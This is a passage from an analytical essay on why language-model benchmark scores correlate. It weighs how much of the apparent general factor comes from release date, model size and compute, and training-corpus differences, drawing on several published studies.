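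Two other results that he reads as change are also small or doubtful. When DeepSeek V3 enters the sample, PC1 turns by 6.4 degrees, which he calls the "Great Rotation". The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the new component is almost the same as the old one. He also reports that the effective number of dimensions rises from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrive. This number is 1 if a single component explains everything and 5 if all five explain the same amount. The 1.9 should be the value for the full set of 19 models, but his eigenvalues for that set give 1.2.

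So the fall in *G* is possible but unproven. More generally, the table of windows implies that the share of the correlation that comes from later models being better is not fixed. For the same benchmarks and the same kinds of model, it can be near zero or near 100%, depending on how many years of models an analyst includes.

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, but cautions that benchmarks whose scores span many years, such as METR's time horizons (estimates of how long a task a model can complete), tend to correlate more highly with one another than benchmarks limited to recent models, such as Fiction.liveBench. In a short post on the same data, Epoch AI also attributes part of the high correlations of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to a long time range. The 0.73 is not adjusted for date, so the figure combines pairs of benchmarks whose correlation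 probably comes mostly from later models being better with pairs for which this contributes little.

### Progress does not follow a straight line

Krakauer's detrending removes only a linear trend. If scores rise along a curve, part of the trend stays behind in the residuals.

Suppose five models come out a year apart and score 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 on each of two benchmarks, so that release date completely determines the scores. A straight line explains 92% of the variance and leaves residuals of 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2 on both benchmarks. The correlation after detrending is therefore +1, and it comes entirely from the part of the trend that the line misses. If progress on the second benchmark slows down instead, with scores of 0, 7, 12, 15 and 16, its residuals are −2, 1, 2, 1 and −2, and the correlation is −1. A partial correlation that adjusts linearly for date can therefore be too high if two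 benchmarks follow similar curves, and too low if one speeds up while the other levels off.

Both kinds of curve occur in practice. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, in the middle of Krakauer's sample. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On individual benchmarks, progress has to slow as scores approach 100%. When Krakauer fits growth curves to the best score so far on each benchmark, he gets S-curves that level off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, but straight lines for GSM8K and MATH. The curve he selects for HumanEval levels off at an impossible 104%. Each fit uses only seven to ten data points.

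For Krakauer's five benchmarks, it is hard to say whether the 0.71 is too high or too low. Fitting a curved trend would be the obvious remedy, but each additional parameter uses up a degree of freedom, and there are only 19 models.

### What happens when PC1 is removed

Krakauer also removes PC1 itself from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations that remain are negative, and the average is −0.24. He expected values scattered around zero if *G* were all that the benchmarks had in common. He takes the negative values as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, where "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another".

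Arithmetic alone would produce an average correlation near −0.24. Removing a component that weights all benchmarks equally amounts to subtracting a model's average rescaled score from each of its rescaled scores. The remainders add up to zero for every model, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another.

The size of the effect follows in one step. A sum that is always zero has a variance of zero. The variance of a sum of K residuals consists of their K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. If each residual has variance v and the average covariance is c, then

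K · v + K(K − 1) · c = 0

The average correlation, c / v, is therefore −1 / (K − 1). For K = 5 benchmarks this is −0.25, whether or not any model specialises. The result is exact only if the weights and the residual variances are equal. Krakauer's weights are nearly equal, at 0.44 to 0.46 (equal weights would each be 0.447).

The same problem arises in psychometric tests. *A comparison of the polytomous Rasch analysis output of RUMM2030 and R*, which compares software for analysing test answers, notes that the number of items directly influences the average residual correlation. It cites a recommendation to treat two items' residual correlation as suspicious if it is more than 0.2 above that average.

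Three of Krakauer's pairs exceed this standard. MMLU with GSM8K (+0.01) only just does, but MATH with GPQA Diamond (+0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (+0.53) are far above it. He calls MATH and GPQA Diamond a reasoning group, and GSM8K and HumanEval an execution group, but the two groups also differ in difficulty. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 90% on GSM8K and HumanEval, which left little room to improve, while their scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond were still rising. Compared with its own average, a strong model would then look weak on the easy pair and strong on the hard pair. Score ceilings alone can produce this pattern, so it isn't good evidence that developers were trading one skill for another.

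Krakauer's check on whether the trade-offs are stable has the same flaw. On four benchmarks, he removes PC1 separately in each of the two middle periods and finds that four of the six correlations keep their sign, all of them negative. But removing PC1 from four benchmarks should make the average correlation about −0.33 in both periods, so arithmetic alone would make most correlations negative both times. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond falls from +0.92 in the earlier period to +0.13 in the later one. He interprets this as reasoning skills diverging, but each correlation is calculated from only seven models.

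The trade-offs are also only relative. With PC1 removed, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond have the most negative correlation, at −0.80, but this covers only the last 10% of the variance. With only date removed, their correlation is +0.47, so models that are good at one for their age tend to be good at the other.

### Larger and newer samples

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the same kind of date adjustment to more models. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests itself, which avoids differences between developers' own reports. In July 2026, 96 entries on its leaderboard had scores on all 12 benchmarks Zhu selected. Some models appear more than once, with different settings for how long they reason. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and PC1 explained 79% of the variance.

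Zhu fitted a three-factor model before and after subtracting a linear trend in release date. The first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points is not comparable to Krakauer's 13, because Zhu leaves out the variance specific to each benchmark and divides the rest among three factors. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which includes zero. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reports that the drop narrowly missed it.

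The result depends heavily on which rows are included. With one row for each of the 89 models, the first factor's share is 90.2% before the adjustment and falls by 24.1 points after it. Using ranks instead of scores raises the share before the adjustment to 94.5%. The first factor also may not be a reliable measure of general ability. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time, refitted the factors, and tried to predict the missing scores. For four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, the first factor explained 11% of the variance in the missing scores, while a plain average of the other scores explained 77%.

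Zhu doesn't calculate how much of the correlation comes from release date, but we can estimate it roughly. A linear trend in release date explains 48% of the variance in the first factor. If date affects the benchmarks only through a general factor, it also accounts for about half of the covariance between any two of them, because that covariance is the product of their slopes on the factor and the factor's variance. The share in Krakauer's sample is two thirds, but the difference may mean nothing, given the doubts about the factor. After adjusting for date, parallel analysis still supports exactly one factor, as it does in Krakauer's data.

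The link with release date is closer in a broader collection of 757 models, analysed in another paper by Zhu, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Release date has a rank correlation of 0.88 with an overall capability score, so it accounts for about 77% of the variance in the models' ranks (0.88 squared). Too many scores were missing to analyse the correlations that remain between benchmarks.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlate as strongly as tests of the same ability. They then repeated the analysis separately on the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 from after it, and report that their findings hold in both groups, so the pattern doesn't come only from differences between the older and newer groups. But the older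 group alone runs from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the autumn of 2024. According to the table of windows, the trend would still account for more than a third of the correlation over a span of that length.

Desai and colleagues also found an exception to the positive manifold. Models that do well on tests of refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on tests of answering harmless ones. If later models scored higher on both kinds of test, that would push this correlation upwards, so either release date has little effect on at least one kind or something else outweighs its effect.

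### What date does and does not remove

Subtracting a date trend removes some real progress because, as Zhu stresses, later models come with newer data, better algorithms and more training after the main run. If developers found a way to make models better at reasoning in general, and each new model used it, detrending would remove the effect of that improvement along with everything else that changed over the same months. A finding that release date accounts for a large share of the correlation is therefore compatible with either a general ability that grows over time or many separate abilities that developers improve in parallel.

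The correlation that remains after adjusting for release date need not come from a general ability either. Krakauer regards the positive manifold among models of nearly the same age as the strongest evidence against a purely statistical *G*, but such models can differ widely in overall performance. His collection includes all three sizes of Claude 3, which came out within about a week of one another. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives the largest 127 points and the smallest 116. The gap is wider for Llama 2, which Meta released in several sizes on a single day in July 2023. The 7-billion-parameter version has 94 points and the 70-billion-parameter version has 114, although with wide margins of error. The best models improve by 14 points a year, so they need well over a year to gain 20 points. Adjusting for release date cannot remove differences between models released at the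 same time, and the most obvious difference between these models is their size.

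## How much comes from compute and model size?

Larger models usually score higher on most benchmarks, probably because developers train them with more compute. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so a developer can increase compute by building a larger model, training it on more text, or both. More compute lowers the model's error in predicting text on many subjects. That text includes law, arithmetic, code and descriptions of everyday scenes, so lower error usually means the model has improved at all of them, and most benchmark tasks draw on at least one.

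*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) tested part of this explanation with chess. Small models were trained to predict the next move in recorded games, but never to predict a reply to check. The legal reply that one model rated most likely was the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The model had learned something about which replies are good from the rest of the games, but it had not learned the rule that a check must be answered, and it gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check. When replies to check were added back to the training, the most advanced models needed less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needs (or 3% to 7.5%, counting a short warm-up).

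General progress only partly makes up for a lack of specific training examples. The gap between chess models with and without the lessons widened as both improved. More compute also doesn't raise every score. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares ten kinds of small model, each trained with several amounts of compute. Average accuracy rose clearly with compute on eight of eleven benchmarks, but it stayed at chance on WinoGrande, as it had for the small *PolyPythias* models, and fell on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

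### Removing size from the scores

Kearns measured how much correlation remains after removing the effect of model size, using the scores of 4,395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran the same tests on every model until March 2025. The models range from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when its creators chose them. The tasks include recognising a shape from the code that draws it and spotting sarcasm.

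For each task, Kearns fitted an S-curve to the scores:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(log n − β)])

Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score from guessing. The curve is halfway between c and 100% when log n equals β, and α sets how steeply it rises. On a task with two options, c is 50%, so the halfway score is 75%. The shape follows earlier work on compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall performance across 36 model sizes and five orders of magnitude of compute followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

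Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Kearns then subtracted the scores predicted from size and correlated the residuals. The mean rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, which, with 19 tasks, lowers PC1's share of the variance from 62% to 49%.

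Kearns does not calculate size's contribution, but the identity used above for release date, r = R + (1 − R)p, gives a rough estimate. With r = 0.64 and p = 0.48, R is 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31, near the middle of the range for individual tasks. Size would therefore account for 0.31 of the 0.64 correlation, or about half.

The eigenvalues allow a second estimate. If all correlations were equal, eigenvalues of 11.70 and 9.34 would correspond to average correlations of 0.59 and 0.46, and size's share would be about two fifths. These averages are a little lower than the rank correlations, perhaps because Kearns calculated the eigenvalues from ordinary correlations. Both estimates depend on the same simplifying assumptions as the estimate for release date.

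*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the same leaderboard using scores on its six whole benchmarks. PC1 explained 76% of the variance. When Sha and Zhao removed the effect of log model size from the scores of 3,502 models, all 15 correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. The correlation between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, fell from about 0.5 to 0.32, which again implies that size supplied about half.

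| Correlation | Before removing size | After removing size | Variance explained by size (R) | Size's share of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns, mean rank correlation of 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 | 31% | 48% |
| Kearns, average implied by the first eigenvalue | 0.59 | 0.46 | 24% | 41% |
| Sha and Zhao, MATH and MuSR | 0.50 | 0.32 | 26% | 53% |

All three rows use largely the same models, many of them fine-tuned from the same few base models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

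Sha and Zhao also found that MATH and MuSR correlate at −0.64 in a selected group of 188 models. They attribute the reversal to model size. But controlling for size in the larger sample leaves a correlation of +0.32, so the choice of those 188 models must also matter.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) had already found a correlation of 0.48 between parameter count and a general factor across 1,232 models. That factor explained 85% of the variance in the models' scores, which may be where Zeng and Papailiopoulos got the figure they attribute to Ilić and Gignac.

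In that later study, Ilić and Gignac compared scores with parameter counts for 577 models, after leaving out two very large ones. Scores on the general factor correlated with parameter count at 0.54 using an ordinary correlation and 0.62 using a rank correlation. The rank correlation is higher because the relation is curved. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until 20 billion, and then rose slowly. Scores on the separate factor for knowledge and reading stopped improving at 15 to 20 billion.

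Burnell and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.70, between their comprehension factor and the logarithm of parameter count, though they had only 29 models. Squaring these correlations shows that size explains between about a quarter and a half of a factor's variance. In Kearns's own data, size explains 47% of the variance in the largest factor. If the general factor were only a stand-in for size, that share should be close to 100%, unless parameter count is a very poor measure of scale.

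Kearns's main evidence is a new statistical model, the structured capabilities model. It is a factor model with an extra step, in which each unobserved capability depends on log size:

capability = w · log(size) + remainder

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + error

The transformation reverses the S-curve, spreading out scores near the guessing level or near 100%. Size can then affect every task, but only through the five capabilities Kearns allowed for.

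An ordinary factor model of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. This change came from rescaling the scores, since the transformation alone, with no size term, gives almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The change is therefore little evidence for Kearns's interpretation that the dominant factor was an illusion created by leaving out size.

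Adding size did improve the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 on the transformed scores (lower is better). Measures of fit without a strong penalty became slightly worse. This is good evidence that size helps to predict scores, but it isn't evidence against a general factor.

The two large factors are also related to each other. Size explains 38% of the variance in one and 55% in the other. If it affects both in the same direction, size alone would make them correlate at about √(0.38 × 0.55) = 0.46. Some of what the tasks have in common therefore appears as a correlation between two narrower factors instead of as one general factor.

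The factors seem to develop in a sensible order as models grow. The first to rise is associated with counting objects and parsing simple formulas. The second involves logic and sarcasm, and the third, found mostly in the largest models, involves tracking changes over several steps. We would expect this if models learn skills in a similar order.

Kearns's prediction test is better evidence on whether size is enough. For each of 19 tasks, Kearns fitted three methods to the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Size alone gave a mean squared error of 3.56 on the transformed scale, compared with 1.47 for principal components of the other 18 tasks and 1.16 for the structured model. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant, but size alone did worse than both on every task. A model's results on other tasks therefore contain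 a lot of information that its parameter count doesn't. That information could reflect better training data, more careful fine-tuning or a general ability, and Kearns makes no causal claim.

### Measuring compute itself

Parameter count is only half of compute, and researchers who use compute itself need to know how much text each model was trained on. Ruan and colleagues collected both numbers where developers had published them. On their eight benchmarks, PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance across 77 base models, and the first three components explained 97%. They describe a model's position on each component as

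position = θ · log(compute) + ν

where θ and ν are the same for all models in a family but differ between families. The models in a family share a developer and usually much of their training recipe. The close fit within families, with over 90% of PC1's variance explained, is therefore good evidence that scale moves many scores together.

However, most open families come in only three to five sizes, and a high figure is easy to get with so few points. With three evenly spaced sizes, a straight line explains at least 75% of the variance as long as scores rise with size. The second and third components, which emphasise reasoning and programming, also generally follow log compute within a family, so compute is related to more than the general component.

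Compute predicts benchmark scores much less well across model families than within one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses compute, estimated from parameters and tokens, to predict scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The regression also includes the developer and release period, so it can separate the effect of growing compute from other changes over time.

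Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 30% to about 49%. Compute accounted for 32% of the variance in scores across all models and 45% among major developers. Depending on the sample, the developer accounted for 14% to 34% and the release period for only 3% to 10%. Even among one developer's models, compute efficiency varied widely, with a gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of 41-fold on MMLU-Pro and 186-fold on hard MATH problems.

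The 32% for compute is close to the 31% that Kearns's results imply for parameter count. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Mertens and colleagues divide the credit among overlapping causes, but using compute, a better measure of scale, does not seem to change the result much for open models. Their analysis can't show how much correlation between benchmarks remains after removing the effect of compute, because they analyse each benchmark separately and don't compare the residuals across benchmarks.

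The small contribution of release period doesn't contradict Krakauer's much larger estimate for date, which includes the growth of compute. The regression's estimate for release period covers only progress that compute and the developer don't account for. Between the first and last periods, the compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, so later models are better partly because compute grew. We can't add the two-thirds share for date to the half for size because they overlap and come from different collections of models.

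Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, separated time from compute in another way. For six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of fine-tuned models exceed at each level of compute, then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held for models from the next. It did for four benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, so the top scores at a given level of compute changed little. In mathematics, the best models kept improving at the same compute. The leaderboard part of this comparison ends in March 2025.

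Their method does not allow the curves to fall as compute grows, so the rise in all six is not in itself evidence that compute raises scores. The curves' predictions for later models are a fairer test. The share of later models below the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Compute therefore helps predict scores, but models with the same compute still vary widely.

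### What parameter count leaves out

A model with seven billion parameters takes seven times as much compute to train on 14 trillion tokens as on two trillion, but controlling for size treats the two versions as identical. The share attributed to size could therefore understate compute's share. Suppose size matters only through compute, and log size and log compute correlate at 0.85. If size explains 31% of the variance in scores, compute would explain 0.31 / 0.85² = 43%. Compute would then account for two thirds of Kearns's correlation, instead of the half attributed to size.

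Little evidence so far suggests that token count explains much beyond what parameter count does. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open models could follow a story character's false belief. Parameter count, token count and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variance in accuracy, and only parameter count had a significant effect. But the study covers only one task and a small sample of models.

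The quality of the training text is harder to measure. Ilić and Gignac list it among the causes they could not examine because they lacked information on enough models. If developers use their best data and most careful fine-tuning for their largest models, controlling for size also removes some of the effect of data and fine-tuning, so the share attributed to size is too high.

Independent noise in benchmark scores doesn't change the share of the correlation between benchmarks that is due to compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) shows that compute correlates strongly with the log probability a model gives to the correct answer, and less strongly with its multiple-choice accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. If this adds independent noise to each benchmark, it reduces both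 the correlation between benchmarks and the part due to compute by the same proportion.

Models can also use more or less compute when they answer. Reasoning models write out long workings first, and the same model can score higher when it is allowed to write more. Kearns's data contain almost none of this variation, because the leaderboard took the answer letter with the highest probability under the model. Zhu's newer scores do contain it, and they include repeated entries for the same model. These entries have the same size and training, so controlling for either cannot remove the differences between them.

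The largest gap in the evidence is in the leading commercial models, whose developers rarely disclose parameter counts or amounts of training data. Ruan and colleagues could place GPT-4 on their components from its benchmark scores, but they had no public figure for its compute. The estimate that size accounts for about half of the correlation comes entirely from open models, and outsiders would have to guess the sizes of the leading commercial models to repeat the calculation for them.

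## What happens when the training corpus itself is varied?

Training otherwise similar models on different text and seeing which scores change tests the corpus explanation more directly than controlling for release date or model size, which leaves the training data unchanged. Differences between corpora could create a correlation, but text that every model shares can't. If these differences explained the correlations, a corpus that was good for one benchmark would be good for most others, even among models of the same size and compute. In the experiments so far, this holds for closely related benchmarks but mostly not for the rest.

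### How errors on different tasks fall together

Many of these experiments measure loss instead of accuracy. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right text, averaged over tokens, so lower is better. On a benchmark, the right text is the correct answer. Loss-to-loss scaling describes how a model's loss on one text or task relates to its loss on another as both fall.

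A short derivation shows where the relation comes from. As compute C grows, the loss on a text x usually falls as a power law towards a floor, E_x:

loss_x = E_x + A / C^a

If the loss on a task y falls towards its own floor as B / C^b, we can solve the first equation for C and substitute:

loss_y − E_y = K · (loss_x − E_x)^(b/a), where K = B / A^(b/a)

The relation no longer depends on compute, so models trained on the same data should lie on a single rising curve, and extra compute only moves a model further down it.

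In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) fitted curves of this form to more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training), then varied one factor at a time. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curves substantially. Changing the tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into fragments, shifted them slightly, and changing the architecture hardly shifted them at all. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once and the optimiser settings made no visible difference. Some downloaded models strayed from the expected curves, possibly because they reuse the same weights in their input and output layers.

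Krakauer suggested that the transformer might be the shared mechanism behind the general factor. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model with a quite different design. When trained on the same data, the two followed nearly the same curves. So the transformer doesn't seem necessary for losses to fall together, though the training objective could still matter, since all the models were trained to predict the next token.

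Their losses for Mamba models of two sizes, each after about eight billion tokens, show the effects of size and data side by side:

| Training corpus | Parameters | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 368 million | 5.42 | 3.26 | 3.10 | 4.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 421 million | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 368 million | 6.35 | 5.08 | 3.31 | 4.17 |
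| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 421 million | 6.07 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 368 million | 6.66 | 5.45 | 3.03 | 3.79 |
| C4 | 421 million | 6.34 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and PIQA asks how to do everyday physical tasks. On every corpus, the larger model has the lower loss on all four tests. The same holds for the Llama models and for a fifth test, ARC-Challenge, so the larger model has the lower loss in all 30 comparisons. But switching from FineWeb-Edu to C4 lowers the loss on HellaSwag and PIQA and raises it on ARC-Easy and MMLU.

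In the earlier equation, the corpus sets the slopes, and differences in compute between models move all the scores in the same direction. Pooling models trained on different corpora puts several curves on the same plot, and the gaps between the curves can weaken the correlation.

This evidence has two main limits. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, and loss can fall without any gain in accuracy. For example, a Mamba model followed its curve on ARC-Challenge but never did better than guessing.

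### Corpora chosen to match a test

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple varied the data to raise particular benchmark scores, using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking. They converted ten million web documents and the training examples of some benchmarks into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and ranked the documents by similarity to each example. A document's score was its best rank across all the examples. They trained a simple classifier to recognise high-scoring documents, applied it to the whole collection, and kept the top 10% of the text.

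When the researchers targeted ten standard benchmarks together, their models matched the average score of models trained on strong existing corpora with 36% to 55% of the compute. Leaked questions don't explain the gain. Targeting the benchmarks' training examples gave an average score of 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for targeting the test questions, and removing documents that overlapped with the test sets made almost no difference.

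On 39 benchmarks outside the targeted ten, however, the same corpus came third, with an average of 44.2%. A corpus aimed at those 39 scored 46.4%, and DCLM-Baseline, a general-purpose corpus, scored 46.3%.

In one experiment, researchers built 11 training corpora, one targeting each of the ten benchmarks and one targeting all ten together. They trained a separate seven-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens from each corpus. Size and compute were the same for every model, so neither can contribute to a correlation. The model trained on the MMLU-targeted corpus scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag. The model trained on the HellaSwag-targeted corpus scored 28.7% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 61.5% on HellaSwag.

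The published scores are enough to calculate how the benchmarks correlate across the 11 corpora. The average over all 45 pairs is only 0.13, and 18 of the 45 correlations are negative. Without the corpus aimed at everything, the average is 0.03. The benchmarks fall into four groups, and the table gives the average correlation within and between them:

| | Exams | Everyday situations | Trivia | Language |
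|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, MMLU) | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.08 | −0.36 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag, PIQA) | | 0.98 | −0.64 | 0.27 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA, WebQuestions) | | | 0.93 | −0.17 |
| Language (LAMBADA, WinoGrande) | | | | 0.68 |

The average correlation is 0.90 within groups of similar tests and −0.06 between groups. In Epoch AI's matrix of real models, the corresponding medians are 0.79 and 0.68. Changing the training data at fixed compute thus reproduces the correlations between similar tests but not those between different tests, which are the part of the positive manifold that most needs explaining.

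The contrast is probably exaggerated. With 11 corpora, an individual correlation can reach 0.6 in either direction by chance. The grouping is based partly on the correlations themselves, which makes the groups look more distinct. Half of the MMLU scores are below 30%, so they are a poor measure of how much those models know. Above all, no developer would build a general model from text chosen to resemble HellaSwag. These corpora differ mainly in their mix of text, and that kind of difference lowers correlations.

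### Ordinary corpora at a fixed size

The Apple researchers also ran a better test with more realistic corpora, training seven-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from each of nine broader corpora. Some used a whole web collection, and others kept only the part that a filter rated highly. Across all nine, the average correlation between the ten benchmarks is 0.31. Two of the nine targeted those same benchmarks, so models trained on them should do well on all ten. Without these two corpora, the average is 0.12.

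One comparison shows why the correlation is so low. Compared with no filtering, the DCLM-Baseline filter raised scores on two benchmarks made of exam questions, MMLU (from 54.6% to 63.1%) and ARC-Easy (from 77.8% to 81.4%), but HellaSwag and PIQA fell by a few tenths of a point.

Noise may hide some of the correlation. On WinoGrande, the best and worst of the nine corpora differ by only 3.1 points, and variation between training runs could account for a good part of that. The nine corpora also come from only two web collections. Still, the correlation of 0.31 is far below the 0.73 that Epoch AI found across real models, which differ enormously in compute as well as in corpora. In the Apple experiments, training on unfiltered text took 4.7 times as much compute to match the targeted corpus. That advantage is small compared with the nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute that Mertens and colleagues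 found.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data for settling the matter. It covers 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from four million to one billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora include several standard web collections, mixtures of them, and versions without code, mathematics or Reddit posts. All the models have scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, so an analyst could vary either the corpus or the model size while holding the other fixed.

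Magnusson and colleagues used the models to study whether a small model can show which corpus will be best for a larger one. Their main results don't establish whether benchmarks correlate across corpora. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), a later paper on the same scores, also examines the choice of corpus and doesn't settle the question either. Since the scores are public, anyone could calculate the correlations.

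*DataDecide* offers some clues about what the calculation would show. The ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of pairwise comparisons at one billion, so differences between corpora are largely stable as models grow. But the scale needed to tell corpora apart varies widely between benchmarks. Very small models are enough to identify good corpora for ARC-Easy, while HellaSwag requires far more compute, and BoolQ scores hardly separate the corpora until the models approach full size. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs on the same corpus can reach two points, so analysts would need to average over the three seeds, and even then noise would pull some correlations towards zero.

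### Web crawls from different years

Training text also changes over time, which links the corpus to the release-date trend. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web corpora, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. They tested every model on text from every year and subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. This excess loss grew steadily with the gap between training and test years, and it was larger when the test text came from after the training year than when it came from before.

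However, Thomas and colleagues measured how well models predict web text, and a closer match to recent web pages may not help with arithmetic or school science.

In *What Improves During Pretraining?* (October 2026), Su, Wu and colleagues used eight versions of PIT-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, one for each crawl year from 2017 to 2024. For 16,239 questions from six benchmarks, they measured each version's loss on the question together with its correct answer. A question's temporal variability score is the standard deviation of its eight losses divided by their mean. A high score suggests that the relevant knowledge is more common in some years' text than in others.

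Su and colleagues report that ARC, PIQA and MMLU have the same profile across the years, but give no figure for how closely the profiles match. The way the yearly versions were produced suggests a simpler explanation than the corpus shifting scores on several benchmarks together.

Su and colleagues describe the eight versions as models trained on yearly partitions of the web. But Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), who built them, report in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* that they are checkpoints from a single training run on web text in date order. The 2024 version was therefore trained on everything the 2017 version was, plus seven more years of text. The learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, also fell steadily over the second half of the run, which usually improves a model by itself. Ordinary progress in training would produce a shared profile even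 if the web had never changed.

Later checkpoints did not score higher on every benchmark. Kelly and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, the checkpoints from 2021 to 2024 averaged about two points lower on IFEval than those from 2013 to 2020. To show whether the year of the text makes benchmark scores rise and fall together, researchers would need separate models for each year, like those of Thomas and colleagues.

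The study's tests for leaked questions are less affected by this problem. Su and colleagues reasoned that if later crawls contained copies of a benchmark, its correct answers should become more probable after its release than the general trend predicts. Because the benchmarks came out in different years, from ARC in 2018 to MMLU in 2021, the researchers could compare changes in newly released benchmarks with changes in the others over the same years. This comparison largely cancels out the run's general progress.

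They found no sign of a boost. Loss on correct answers was slightly higher after release, by 0.016, and the models' preference for correct over incorrect answers didn't detectably change. On the questions with high temporal variability, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

They also searched 55 billion tokens of the web corpus for 13-token sequences that appear in the benchmark questions. They found matches for 3.1% of the high-variability questions and 2.0% of the low-variability ones, mostly on source pages such as WikiHow articles, without an answer key. Years with more matches did not have lower losses on the matching questions. But the search covered only ten files per year, about a twentieth of the amount of text PIT-4B was trained on, so it could easily have missed copies. It also doesn't show whether other models' training data contained the questions.

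For their main result, Su and colleagues tracked six other models, from four families with different corpora, through their training. Early on, the models did about equally well on high- and low-variability questions. By the end, they did better on the high-variability questions in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 7.3 points on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The results were similar across families, which suggests that models trained on different corpora learn things in a partly similar order.

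However, question difficulty explains much of this gap. The gap shrinks to 3.7 points after adjusting for the average loss on each question, and to 1.4 points after also adjusting for how well PIT-4B itself answers.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 MMLU questions from HELM. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

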